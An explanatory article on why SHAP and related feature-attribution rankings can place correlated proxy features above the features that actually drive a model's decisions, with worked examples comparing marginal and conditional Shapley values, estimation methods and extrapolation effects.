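# Why feature attribution rankings can place correlated proxies above the features that drive a model's decisions

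## What does a SHAP ranking measure, and what would make it wrong?

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each input variable, or feature, a share of the credit for it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a calculation from game theory to give every feature a score for each prediction. Analysts then usually average the absolute values of those scores over many predictions and rank the features from highest to lowest. When features are correlated, the top of that ranking may not show what drives the model's decisions, because a feature with hardly any effect on the output may rank above the features that determine it.

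Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, gives a small example of a risk-scoring model whose decision rule is known. The rule puts a weight of 0.55 on transaction velocity (the pace of recent transactions), 0.35 on device age and 0.05 on a geography risk score. Geography is a proxy because it is correlated with the features that matter but has almost no effect of its own. Pandey compares three rankings, one in the right order, one with geography first and one with geography second.

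Pandey tells the rankings apart with a simple perturbation test, which sets a feature to zero and measures how much the prediction changes. Zeroing velocity changes the prediction by 45.1%, while zeroing geography changes it by less than 4%. A consistency score, meant to compare the claimed ranking with these measured effects, falls from 0.907 for the correct order to 0.357 when geography is ranked first. Accuracy stays the same throughout because the explanation is added after the decision and doesn't alter it. When geography is ranked second, above a feature with seven times its weight, the score is still 0.901 and the error is not flagged.

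Pandey reports no SHAP run, so the experiments don't show whether SHAP would produce the bad ranking. They use synthetic data made to resemble production patterns, including attribution rankings, and Pandey seems to have supplied the three orderings to test the score. The measured effects, 0.451 and 0.036, equal 0.55 × 0.82 and 0.05 × 0.72, the changes in a weighted sum when inputs of 0.82 and 0.72 are each set to zero. The consistency scores are harder to reconstruct from the printed formula, (r + 1)/2, where r is the rank correlation between claimed and measured importance. The formula gives exactly 1 for the correct order, but the reported score is 0.907. With three features and no ties, the only other possible values are 0, 0.25 and 0.75.

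Pandey also describes a real access and risk-scoring system, run under the US model-risk guidance SR 11-7, in which the attributions kept pointing to geography while a behavioural signal drove the decisions. Engineers debugged the wrong feature, and the audit documents recorded a false reason. The paper gives no data for this episode, so the example illustrates a wrong ranking but is not evidence that SHAP produces one. Showing that requires working out what SHAP computes.

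### Sharing credit among players

The underlying problem is about dividing money. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, picture a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Any group of employees is a coalition S, and v(S) is the profit on a day when exactly that group works. How much one employee adds depends on who else is there, so no single day settles what that person's work is worth. The Shapley value averages over all the possibilities:

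φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain player i, where d is the number of players and |S| is the number in the coalition. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the players arrive one at a time in random order. The second bracket is what i adds to S. With two players, the formula is the plain average of what a player adds alone and what it adds when the other is already present. The scores of all players sum to v(everyone) − v(no one).

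In SHAP, the players are features, and they divide the difference between this prediction and the average one. Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley formula is the only additive scheme with three properties: the scores sum to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. This result holds for a given value function v, but neither the theorem nor the trained model determines which v to use. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that SHAP scores are the correct ones, although it is often taken to do so.

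### What it means for a feature to be missing

A model that expects three numbers can't run on two, so to compute v(S) we need a rule for what output to assign when only the features in S are known. This rule is called the value function, and most of the problems with correlated features start with how we choose it.

The simplest choice is to fill the gaps with fixed baseline values such as zeros. Chen and colleagues show that this can be arbitrary, using a linear model that takes height, weight and gender as inputs. The same man's gender gets a score of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the two models are equivalent. It is therefore common to average the model's output over many fill-ins from real data instead, and there are two main ways to draw them. Here, x_S denotes the known values of the case at hand and X_R denotes the remaining features, treated as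 random.

Marginal Shapley values draw the remaining features from the data without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional Shapley values draw them only from cases that agree with the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

(Many papers call the marginal form "interventional" and the conditional form "observational".) Suppose a health model uses weight and body mass index (BMI), and we treat BMI as missing for a person who weighs 120 kg. The marginal form fills in a BMI from anyone in the data, so the model may have to score a 120 kg person with a BMI of 19, who would be 2.5 metres tall. The conditional form draws only from people of about the same weight. This avoids impossible combinations, but it lets the value of one feature influence what is filled in for another.

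*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters with a minimal example. A model has two features, each 0 or 1. It outputs the first and doesn't use the second, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two features are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. When both are 1, the model outputs 1. Its average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 of credit to assign.

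| Known features | v, conditional | v, marginal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| first only | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal form, the first feature adds 0.5 in either position, so it scores 0.5. The second feature adds nothing in either position, so it scores 0. Under the conditional form, the first feature adds 0.5 alone but nothing once the second is known, which averages to 0.25. The same calculation gives the second feature a score of 0.25.

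Only one row of the table differs. Knowing that the second feature is 1 lets us infer that the first is 1, and therefore what the model will output. The conditional form counts that inference as a contribution, so a feature the model doesn't use ties with the only one it does. With more correlated features, the unused feature can rank higher. This result still satisfies all the axioms. As Janzing and colleagues point out, the rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing applies to v, and the second feature does add something in the conditional v. Readers tend to assume that the rule applies to the model.

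Both quantities are called SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation but, because it is hard to compute, approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that features are independent. Chen and colleagues list KernelSHAP (the general-purpose version), LinearSHAP, DeepSHAP and one variant of TreeSHAP as using marginal values. The other variant of TreeSHAP approximates conditional values. Where a decision tree splits on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of the data that went that way. Two analysts can therefore compute different quantities from the same tree model and both report them as "SHAP values".

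Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two forms generally agree only if the features are independent. They conclude more broadly that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they want authors to report the value function along with the ranking. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods define importance differently, so bad estimates don't account for all of this disagreement.

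Estimation also adds errors. Thirty features have more than a billion coalitions, so general-purpose algorithms sample some of them, which adds random noise to the scores. Sampling noise is nearly the only estimation problem for marginal values. Conditional values also require the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, for every coalition. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet. Hardly anyone in a dataset has exactly that height, so there is almost nothing to average. Programs instead use near matches, an assumed bell-shaped distribution or a second trained model. The true conditional averages are unknown outside artificial data, so it is hard to tell how far off the results are.

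### From single predictions to a ranking

For a linear model the marginal scores need no sampling at all. Let f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, and let μᵢ be the average of feature i in the reference data. On average a missing feature contributes βᵢμᵢ, and once known it contributes βᵢxᵢ. The difference is the same whichever other features are already known, so averaging over coalitions changes nothing:

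φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

The score is the weight times the distance from the mean. The scores add up from the average prediction. (Lundberg and Lee print the constant term of the model as the starting point, which is right only if the weighted feature means sum to zero.)

In the risk model, if velocity and geography both average 0.5, a customer with velocity at 0.82 and geography at 0.72 gets SHAP scores of 0.55 × 0.32 = 0.176 for velocity and 0.05 × 0.22 = 0.011 for geography, a ratio of sixteen to one. The velocity score is well below the 0.451 from the zeroing test because SHAP compares the customer with an average one, not one with almost no transactions. If the customer's velocity were exactly average, its score would be 0 and geography would rank higher. Velocity would still be a model driver, a feature whose value moves the output substantially when the others stay fixed. But SHAP divides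 up only the difference between this customer's risk score and the average, and velocity would contribute nothing to that difference.

A global ranking averages the absolute values of the local scores. Without absolute values, each feature's marginal scores in a linear model would average to zero over the reference data. With them, a feature's global score is the size of its weight times its average distance from its mean. For geography to rank first in Pandey's model, its average distance would have to be more than 11 times velocity's, because velocity's weight is 11 times geography's (0.55/0.05). If both features lie between 0 and 1, no average distance can exceed 0.5, so velocity's would have to be under about 0.045, which means velocity would be nearly constant across customers.

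This calculation does not use correlation. Pandey blames the false ranking on "feature correlation in training", but if the model is a weighted sum, as it appears to be, correlation cannot reorder its marginal scores. Correlation could change the ranking only if the scores were conditional values, or if training had shifted weight onto geography, in which case geography would no longer have a negligible effect. These two faults need different remedies, and the published example does not distinguish between them.

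*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for spotting money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. It ranks features globally by their average absolute SHAP value over a test set. Days since birth, in effect the customer's age, comes first (1.31), followed by a count of account openings (1.21) and the time since the latest opening (0.81). These three account for 19.5% of the total attribution. The next twelve features describe transaction patterns and together account for 26.5%. Transaction behaviour therefore outweighs account demographics as a group, even though each of its features ranks below all three demographic ones. Part of the reason may be that the model uses the ratio of credits to debits over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, so these four features share the attribution that a single ratio might have received.

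How SHAP divides credit among near-copies of a feature depends on the value function, and under marginal values it also depends on how training happened to spread the weight among them. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* acknowledges that these ratios may be collinear, but its reason for treating the matter as settled, that SHAP works directly on the model's output, doesn't remove either dependence.

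Averaging can also hide a feature that has a large effect on a few predictions. A feature that shifts only 1% of predictions, by 5 units each, has an average effect of 0.05, so it ranks below one that shifts every prediction by 0.1. In a fraud model, that 1% may be the only cases that matter.

### Model drivers and outcome causes

Even if the money-mule ranking is computationally sound and age moves that model's scores more than any other feature, this would not show that being a certain age makes anyone launder money. Age could be a model driver without being an outcome cause. An outcome cause is a variable that brings about the predicted outcome in the world, whether or not the model uses it.

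Janzing and colleagues distinguish a property of a person from the number entered into the program. Entering a different age can change the output without changing the customer's actual age. In that narrow sense, a program's inputs cause its output, and marginal Shapley values describe the effect of changing those inputs. Sarpong and Commey sound stricter, holding that most attribution methods measure associations and become causal only under assumptions that authors seldom state. The two positions are compatible if we specify whether the change is made in the world or in the program's input. Changing a person's weight also changes their body mass index, but changing the weight field in a spreadsheet does not.

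Researchers often treat SHAP scores, which describe a model, as evidence about relationships in the data. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business papers that made substantive use of SHAP or of LIME, an older method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. About 42.5% of the papers, or some 77, interpreted scores this way. One used SHAP to say which smartphone features customers prefer, and another to identify what satisfies hotel guests. Wang and colleagues accept using such scores to generate hypotheses but not to test them. Their objection applies even if SHAP describes the model perfectly, because a model can predict well from features that don't cause the outcome.

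Pandey's wording also blurs the difference between what drives the model's score and what causes fraud. The paper defines the failure as an explanation that highlights a proxy instead of "the true causal signal", and calls the correct order the causal ranking. Its test zeroes an input and reruns the model, which can establish that velocity drives the score, but not whether fast transactions cause fraud or merely accompany it.

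In the two-feature model, suppose the first feature records whether a login came from a new device and the second records whether a thief has taken over the account, as established by a slow manual check. The two always coincide in the data, and the model uses only the device feature. The marginal ranking gives that feature all the credit, which is correct as a description of the model but wrong as a list of causes, because the takeover causes the theft. The conditional ranking gives the takeover half the credit, which is false as a description of the decision function but closer to the truth about the crime. An auditor who has to certify what the system acts on needs the marginal ranking. A fraud team might get more out of the conditional ranking, but could not tell from it which feature is the cause, since both score 0.25.

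## How can a feature that the model barely uses be ranked first?

In the two-feature example, the features tie in every case, not only when both equal 1. Janzing and colleagues derive the unused feature's conditional score as x₁/2 − 1/4, which is 0.25 when both features equal 1 and −0.25 when both equal 0. The feature the model uses gets the same scores. Both features' scores average 0.25 in absolute size, so a global ranking of conditional values ranks them equally, even though changing the unused feature never changes the output.

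A feature the model ignores can get credit without being a copy of one it uses. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives an example with two features, x and y. Nearly all cases are either (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and a very small number are (5, 5). The model outputs y² and ignores x. For a (5, 5) case the output is 25, about 22.5 above the average of 2.5. Each feature equals 5 only in these cases, so knowing either one is enough to infer the output. Whichever we learn first adds the whole 22.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a score of about 11.25.

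In the common cases x is always 1, so its value tells us almost nothing and its score is close to zero. An unused feature can therefore take half the credit in a rare case while hardly showing up in the global ranking. Sundararajan and Najmi also note that y gets the full 22.5 if it is the only feature on the list, so adding x, which the model ignores, halves y's score.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model fitted to real data on 442 diabetes patients. The model uses up to ten features to predict how far the disease will have progressed after a year. They fitted it with Lasso, a form of linear regression that can set the weights of less useful features to exactly zero. Only three features had non-zero weights: body mass index (399), one of the blood measurements (291) and blood pressure (4.9). The other seven, which include age and sex, have no effect on the output, yet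 conditional Shapley values gave them non-zero scores. Correlation may not explain all of this, because exact matches between patients are scarce and that alone can produce false credit. Starting with a case where we know the distribution exactly helps separate the two effects.

### One driver and one proxy

Take a linear model with two features, f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Both features are standardised (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and jointly normal, with correlation r. For such features, the average value of x₂ among cases with a given x₁ is r·x₁, and the other way round. That is all we need to fill in the conditional value function:

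| Known features | v |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| x₁ only | b₁x₁ + r·b₂x₁ |
| x₂ only | b₂x₂ + r·b₁x₂ |
| both | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ |

When x₁ comes first, it adds the value in the "x₁ only" row. When it comes second, it adds the difference between "both" and "x₂ only". Its attribution is the average of the two, and the same steps give the attribution of x₂:

attribution 1 = b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

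attribution 2 = b₂x₂ + (r/2)(b₁x₂ − b₂x₁)

Rozenfeld (2024) derives the same formulas in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* and finds the terms with r hard to interpret. In the table, each feature gains half of what it predicts about the other feature's term and loses half of what the other feature predicts about its own. If the model ignores x₁, then b₁ = 0, so x₁ loses nothing and still gains (r/2)b₂x₁.

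For the global ranking we need the average absolute size of each attribution. Both attributions are normal with mean zero, so this is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, and we can rank by variance. The variance of attribution 1 is

b₁²(1 − 3r²/4) + b₂²r²/4 + b₁b₂r(1 − r²/2)

and swapping b₁ and b₂ gives the variance of attribution 2. Subtracting one from the other leaves

(b₁² − b₂²)(1 − r²)

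The factor 1 − r² is never negative, so the gap between the variances shrinks as the correlation strengthens but never changes sign. The feature with the larger weight ranks first until r reaches 1 or −1, where the gap disappears and the two features tie.

Pandey's risk model has weights of 0.55 for velocity and 0.05 for geography. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two features, the standard deviations of their conditional attributions are 0.37 and 0.28, compared with 0.55 and 0.05 for their marginal attributions. The correlation raises geography's score more than fivefold and reduces the ratio of velocity's score to geography's from 11 to 1 to about 4 to 3, but geography still ranks second.

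Engineers knew about this effect from sensitivity analysis, the study of which uncertain inputs matter most in a simulation. They use a version of the Shapley value called Shapley effects, where v(S) is the share of the output's variance that the known inputs explain. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive these shares for two normal inputs. The two shares, multiplied by the total variance, differ by the same (b₁² − b₂²)(1 − r²). An input that is not in the model still gets a share of r²/2, or about 40% at a correlation of 0.9. The field calls this "Shapley's joke", according to *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022).

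With shares of variance, adding more proxies for the same driver doesn't change the order either. If the output depends on a single driver, no proxy explains additional variance once we know that driver, and before we know it, no proxy explains more than the driver would. The driver's average share is therefore at least as large as any proxy's.

### Single cases can reverse

The global result says nothing about an individual prediction. Let the model be f = x₁ with r = 0.9, and take a case with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1. The formulas give

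attribution 1 = 0.5 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.05

attribution 2 = 0.45 × 1 = 0.45

The unused feature gets nine times the credit of the only feature the model uses. About one in ten cases with x₁ = 0.5 has an x₂ of 1 or more, so this case isn't unusual.

When x₂ = 1, we expect x₁ to be 0.9. If we learn x₂ first, the expected output rises from 0 to 0.9, and learning x₁ then lowers it to 0.5. The driver gets −0.4 in this order and +0.5 in the other, which nearly cancel. In general, the unused feature ranks first whenever x₁ lies between 0 and r·x₂, meaning that the driver is closer to its average than we would expect from the proxy.

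When the correlation r is positive, the unused feature ranks first in a fraction arcsin(r)/π of cases. This fraction is one sixth at r = 0.5 and 36% at r = 0.9, and it approaches half as r approaches 1. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, ran this model on 500 simulated cases with a correlation of 0.85. The unused feature ranked first in more than 30% of them, close to the 32% that the formula predicts. They used the exact conditional distributions, so estimation error did not cause this result.

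### Other drivers have no such protection

In this linear, normal setting, a proxy can rank globally above other drivers, but not above the one it stands in for. Suppose the model is f = x₁ + b·x₂, where x₂ is independent of everything else. The data also contain a proxy that the model doesn't use, whose correlation with x₁ is 0.9. The proxy's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.45, so any independent driver with a weight below 0.45 ranks below it.

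Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give an example with the model x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ and x₂ is independent of both. The Shapley effect of x₃ is 0.2028, so an input with a thousandth of the others' weight gets about a fifth of the credit. Their formulas give shares of 0.30 for x₁ and 0.50 for x₂. These two inputs have the same weight in the model, and x₁ gets less credit only because it has a proxy.

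More copies make this worse. Cho and Joseph point out that when all p inputs are perfectly correlated, each gets 1/p of the credit, however many of them the model's formula leaves out. If x₁ has a weight of 1 and appears in four identical columns, each column scores x₁/4, so an independent feature with a weight of only 0.3 ranks first. For a feature with a weight of 0.05 to rank first, the data would need 21 identical columns. Such a dataset is unlikely, though tables with many near-copies of the same quantity, such as one ratio over a series of time windows, come closer to this.

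### A proxy that summarises several drivers

A proxy can also reach the top much more easily. Suppose the model adds up k independent standardised features, f = x₁ + … + x_k, and the data also contain an index that the model never uses. The index equals that sum divided by √k, which keeps its standard deviation at 1.

The features arrive in random order. A driver adds its own value, xᵢ, if it arrives before the index, and nothing if it arrives after, because the index already determines the output. Each case occurs half the time, so each driver's score is xᵢ/2. The drivers' scores sum to f/2, and the index gets the other f/2.

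The index's attribution has a standard deviation of √k/2 and each driver's has one of 1/2, so the unused index ranks first, with a spread √k times that of any driver. With nine drivers, its bar in a SHAP summary chart would be about three times as long as any of theirs. For shares of variance the factor is k, since the index gets half the variance and the k drivers split the other half equally.

In the earlier case, the output depended on a single driver, so no other feature could predict it better. When the output depends on several drivers, a feature that summarizes them well predicts it better than any one of them alone, and conditional Shapley values give the summary credit for that. A credit bureau's score or a hospital's severity index could be such a feature.

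The risk model's weights show that a barely used feature can rank first by combining just two drivers. Suppose velocity (x₁) and device age (x₂) are independent, with weights of 0.55 and 0.35, and geography (x₃), with a weight of 0.05, is their equal-weight summary, (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Nothing in Pandey's paper suggests that geography really has this form. The calculation only shows what it would take for geography to rank first.

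Because x₃ depends entirely on the other two, the output for any case in the data equals 0.585x₁ + 0.385x₂. The value function is then:

| Known features | v |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| velocity only | 0.585x₁ |
| device age only | 0.385x₂ |
| geography only | 0.686x₃ |
| any two, or all three | the full output |

Geography comes first in a third of the orders and adds 0.686x₃. In a sixth of them it comes second, after velocity, and adds the missing 0.385x₂. In another sixth it comes second, after device age, and adds the missing 0.585x₁. In the remaining third it comes last and adds nothing. Its weighted average contribution is 0.259x₁ + 0.226x₂. The same procedure gives 0.309x₁ − 0.017x₂ for velocity and 0.017x₁ + 0.176x₂ for device age, and the three averages add up to the model's output.

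The standard deviations of these attributions are 0.34 for geography, 0.31 for velocity and 0.18 for device age, so geography ranks first despite having the smallest weight. The order stays the same even if we set that weight to zero, which changes the figures to 0.32, 0.29 and 0.16. Geography ranks first because it correlates with both drivers. Each correlation is only 0.71, but together they give geography a correlation of 0.98 with the output. When it correlated with velocity alone, it ranked second, even though that correlation was 0.9.

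### What noise in the summary changes

Real summaries are rarely exact, and in the three-feature example a little noise restores the order at the top of the ranking. The next table shows the same calculation with independent normal noise making up 19% of geography's variance, which gives geography a correlation of 0.9 with the exact summary. All figures are standard deviations of attributions.

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional, exact summary | Conditional, noisy summary |
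| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Velocity | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Device age | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Geography | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Geography drops to second once noise in the summary exceeds roughly 5% of its variance, because velocity then adds information that geography lacks and regains some of its credit. It still ranks well above device age, even though device age has seven times geography's weight.

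With enough drivers, even a noisy summary of them can rank first. Suppose the model adds up ten independent features with equal weights of 1, and half the variance of the unused index is noise. The index still explains half of the output's variance, while each driver explains a tenth. The index's attribution has a standard deviation of 1.14, against 0.87 for each driver, so it ranks first.

In that example, the index has a correlation of only 0.22 with each driver. An analyst who checks for pairs of strongly correlated features would find none, and might reasonably assume that correlation isn't distorting the ranking. Regressing each feature on all the others would be a better check, because the drivers together explain half of the index's variance.

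### Estimating the conditional averages

So far we have known the joint distribution. In practice we have only rows of data, and each coalition needs its own conditional average. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compare the main ways to estimate them:

- The independence method gives marginal Shapley values, which are biased as estimates of conditional ones when features are dependent.
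- The empirical method draws missing values from rows that resemble the case.
- Parametric methods assume a shape for the joint distribution, such as the normal, and calculate the conditional distributions from it.
- Generative methods train a model to produce plausible missing values.
- Regression methods skip the missing values and predict the model's output directly from the known features, with either one regression per coalition or a single regression for all of them.

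The empirical method is the clearest example of how sparse data can create false credit. Ideally, it would use only rows that exactly match the known values, but with continuous features, the case being explained may be the only such row. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the first feature learned then identifies the case and gets credit for the entire difference between the model's output for that case and the average output, while the rest get none. Averaged over all orders in which the features can be learned, every feature gets an equal share.

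A feature that the model ignores, and that is independent of every other feature, still gets the same score as the strongest driver, so correlation isn't the cause. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would give all ten features the same score. The seven that the model doesn't use would then get 70% of the credit for every patient.

The usual remedy is to accept near matches. Sundararajan and Najmi counted two patients as matching on a feature if their values differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations, and then tried 0.2. The attributions changed with this tolerance, and the two researchers found no clear way to choose it. Even near matches become rare as more features have to match. If a patient is exactly average on several independent, normally distributed features, then with 442 patients and a tolerance of 0.1, about 35 would match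 on one feature, about three on two, and probably none on three.

Olsen and colleagues use a smoother version, which weights rows by distance from the case instead of applying a cut-off, but it has the same difficulty. If the tolerance is so wide that every row counts as similar, the result is the marginal value, and an unused feature scores zero. If it is so narrow that only the case itself counts, all features tie. An analyst who picks a tolerance in between also sets how much credit unused features get, probably without meaning to.

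Checking that the attributions add up correctly won't reveal errors in the estimates of v. We know v exactly when no features are known (the average output) and when all are known (the prediction), so estimation errors affect only the coalitions in between. With two features, suppose the estimate of v is too high by e₁ when only x₁ is known and by e₂ when only x₂ is known. Attribution 1 is then too high by (e₁ − e₂)/2 and attribution 2 is too low by the same amount, so their sum is still correct.

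Assuming a distribution avoids the shortage of matching rows, but it works well only if the assumption is close to the truth. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on simulated data with eight features, where they could calculate the true values. When the features were normally distributed, the parametric methods gave the most accurate attributions, as expected, since most of them assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution. When the features came from a Burr distribution instead, the parametric methods were notably less accurate.

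Regression makes no such assumption, but there is a lot of it to do. Fourteen features have 16,384 coalitions. Olsen and Christensen's proposal is to use TabPFN, a neural network that its developers pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets and that can make predictions for a new table without further training. It was the most accurate regression method in their simulations, though it did worse when the model to explain was a random forest, whose output changes in jumps. On a census dataset with fourteen features, explaining 162 cases took about three days, against 35 for a tree-based alternative that was slightly more accurate. (TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the alternative on an ordinary processor, so the times aren't directly comparable.)

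For real data the true conditional values are unknown, so Olsen and Christensen judge each method by the average squared difference between the model's output and the estimated v(S). On measurements of abalone, a shellfish, where the average correlation between features is 0.89, the independence method scores 8.68, the best TabPFN version scores 1.14, and several other methods that account for dependence score between 1.15 and 1.30. The measure clearly penalises ignoring the dependence. It is less useful for judging how good the other methods are, because a few known features seldom determine the output, so even the true v(S) would not score zero. It also averages over coalitions, so two methods with similar scores could still rank the features differently.

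Taufiq and colleagues also tested estimated conditional values on two real datasets, one of 6,172 criminal defendants and one on crime in US communities. They added two artificial columns correlated with race, and built classifiers that relied only on race for realistic inputs. The classifiers used the artificial columns only for off-data inputs, which exact conditional values ignore. In both datasets, one or other of the artificial columns ranked first in more cases than race did. This doesn't contradict the result that a driver globally stays ahead of its proxy, because the test counted two proxies together and ranked features in single cases, where reversals are common anyway. The true conditional values were unknown, so we also can't tell how much of the effect came from estimation.

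Estimation error can even make a ranking look better than it should. In the risk model with an exact summary, geography leads velocity by only 0.34 to 0.31, and about 5% noise is enough to reverse their order. An estimator that captures the relation between geography and the two drivers imprecisely could also put velocity first. The analyst would then see the right feature at the top and have no reason to suspect that a more accurate estimate of the same quantity would put geography there.

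## Can a proxy still come first if unused features get no credit?

Marginal Shapley values give an unused feature a score of exactly zero, whatever it is correlated with, so the unused index that outranked nine drivers in the conditional ranking would come last. But the marginal ranking of the features the model does use, including those it barely uses, can still be a poor guide to the model's decisions.

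### Spread

In Pandey's risk model, geography (weight 0.05) can rank above velocity (weight 0.55) only if geography varies more than 11 times as much.

Such a gap can be harmless. If geography ran from 0 to 100 and velocity from 0 to 1, geography would probably rank first, and rightly, because moving it across its whole range would change the output by 5, versus 0.55 for velocity. In that case, comparing the raw weights would be a mistake.

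The ranking is more misleading when the gap comes from the choice of customers. Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 0.25 across all the bank's customers, but velocity's is only 0.02 among corporate accounts with steady payment schedules. On those accounts, the attribution scores have a standard deviation of 0.0125 for geography and 0.011 for velocity, so geography ranks first. The decision function hasn't changed, and a sudden burst of transactions on one of these accounts would still raise its risk score much more than a change in geography would.

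### Cancellation

In the model f = 10x₁ − 9x₂ + 3x₃, all three features are standardised. x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.99, like an account's balance this month and last month, and x₃ is independent of both. The marginal scores have standard deviations of 10, 9 and 3, so x₃ ranks last.

But x₁ and x₂ nearly always move together, so their terms mostly cancel. The variance of 10x₁ − 9x₂ is 100 + 81 − 2 × 10 × 9 × 0.99 = 2.8, so their joint standard deviation is about 1.7, well below x₃'s 3. x₃ accounts for 76% of the variance in the output.

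| Feature | Marginal score | Conditional score | Effect of a typical change within the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 10 | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| x₂ | 9 | 0.72 | 1.27 |
| x₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first two columns of figures are standard deviations. For the last column, we multiply each feature's weight by the standard deviation it still has once we know the other features. That remaining standard deviation is only 0.14 for x₁ and x₂. Conditional values and the last column both rank x₃ first in this example.

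In a perturbation test, raising x₁ by one standard deviation while holding x₂ fixed moves the output by 10, so the marginal ranking describes the formula correctly. However, that increase in x₁ is about seven times the usual gap between x₁ and the value predicted from x₂, and hardly any real account would have a gap that large.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, point out that we can't recover the joint importance of two features from measures of each one alone. This is true of a global SHAP ranking, which discards the signs, but the scores for a single case keep them. When x₁ = x₂ = 1, the scores are +10 and −9, which add up to the pair's real contribution of 1. This is why grouping correlated features can help.

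### Inputs outside the data

Marginal values also depend on what the model does with inputs it never met in training. In the earlier example with two features that are always equal, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur. Call the model's outputs for them a and b, and suppose that it outputs 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). For the case (1, 1), the marginal scores work out as

first feature: (1 + a − b)/4

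second feature: (1 + b − a)/4

A model that copies the first feature has a = 1 and b = 0, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. A model that copies the second has a = 0 and b = 1, so the scores swap. The two models agree on every case that can occur, so their opposite rankings come entirely from off-data inputs. The training data doesn't determine a and b, which depend on how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

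Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) studied this problem in permutation importance, an older method that shuffles one feature's column and measures how much the prediction error grows. They didn't test SHAP, but shuffling creates the same kind of input as marginal fill-ins. For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men.

They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to see what a flexible model does with such inputs. Each forest learned from 200 cases in which the outcome was x₁ plus a little noise. The other feature, x₂, had no effect but was strongly correlated with x₁. Within the data, the forests' output depended almost entirely on x₁. No cases combined a large value of one feature with a small value of the other, so for those combinations each tree reused an average from one end of the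 data, and which end could depend on x₂. Shuffling x₂ created many of these combinations and changed the output, so x₂ appeared important.

So x₂ isn't strictly an unused feature of these forests, and giving it some credit in the marginal values would be correct if we care about the whole function. But those values would be misleading about the decisions the forests make on real cases.

In a larger simulation, Hooker and Mentch used ten features with known weights and correlated only the first two, which each had a weight of 1. When all ten features were independent, permutation importance gave the correct order for a linear model, a random forest and a neural network. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked the correlated pair above three other features of the same weight, and frequently above one with a weight of 1.2. The linear model kept the correct order. In a variant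 where the correlated features each had a weight of 0.8, more data reduced the error, but the pair still ranked too high with 5,000 cases when the correlation was strong.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to SHAP, using data on 506 Boston neighbourhoods. They fitted a linear regression that included the product of every pair of features and explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. For one case with a predicted house value of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), the property-tax feature had a SHAP score of 448. All the scores must sum to the prediction minus the average of about 22.5, or roughly −16.5, so the other features' scores had to total roughly −465. The model predicted values as low as −1,000 for some of the artificial inputs used to calculate the score of 448.

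The same study found that extrapolation had little effect on a random forest and a neural network. Hooker and Mentch's simulations showed the reverse pattern, in which the linear model was safe. The difference is probably because products of features can grow very large when the features take unusual combinations of values, whereas a forest can only average outcomes from its training data. The order at the top of the Boston ranking also changed less than the scores did. Tax and highway access came first under SHAP and still came first when Borgonovo and colleagues used a version of permutation importance that keeps shuffled values close to realistic combinations.

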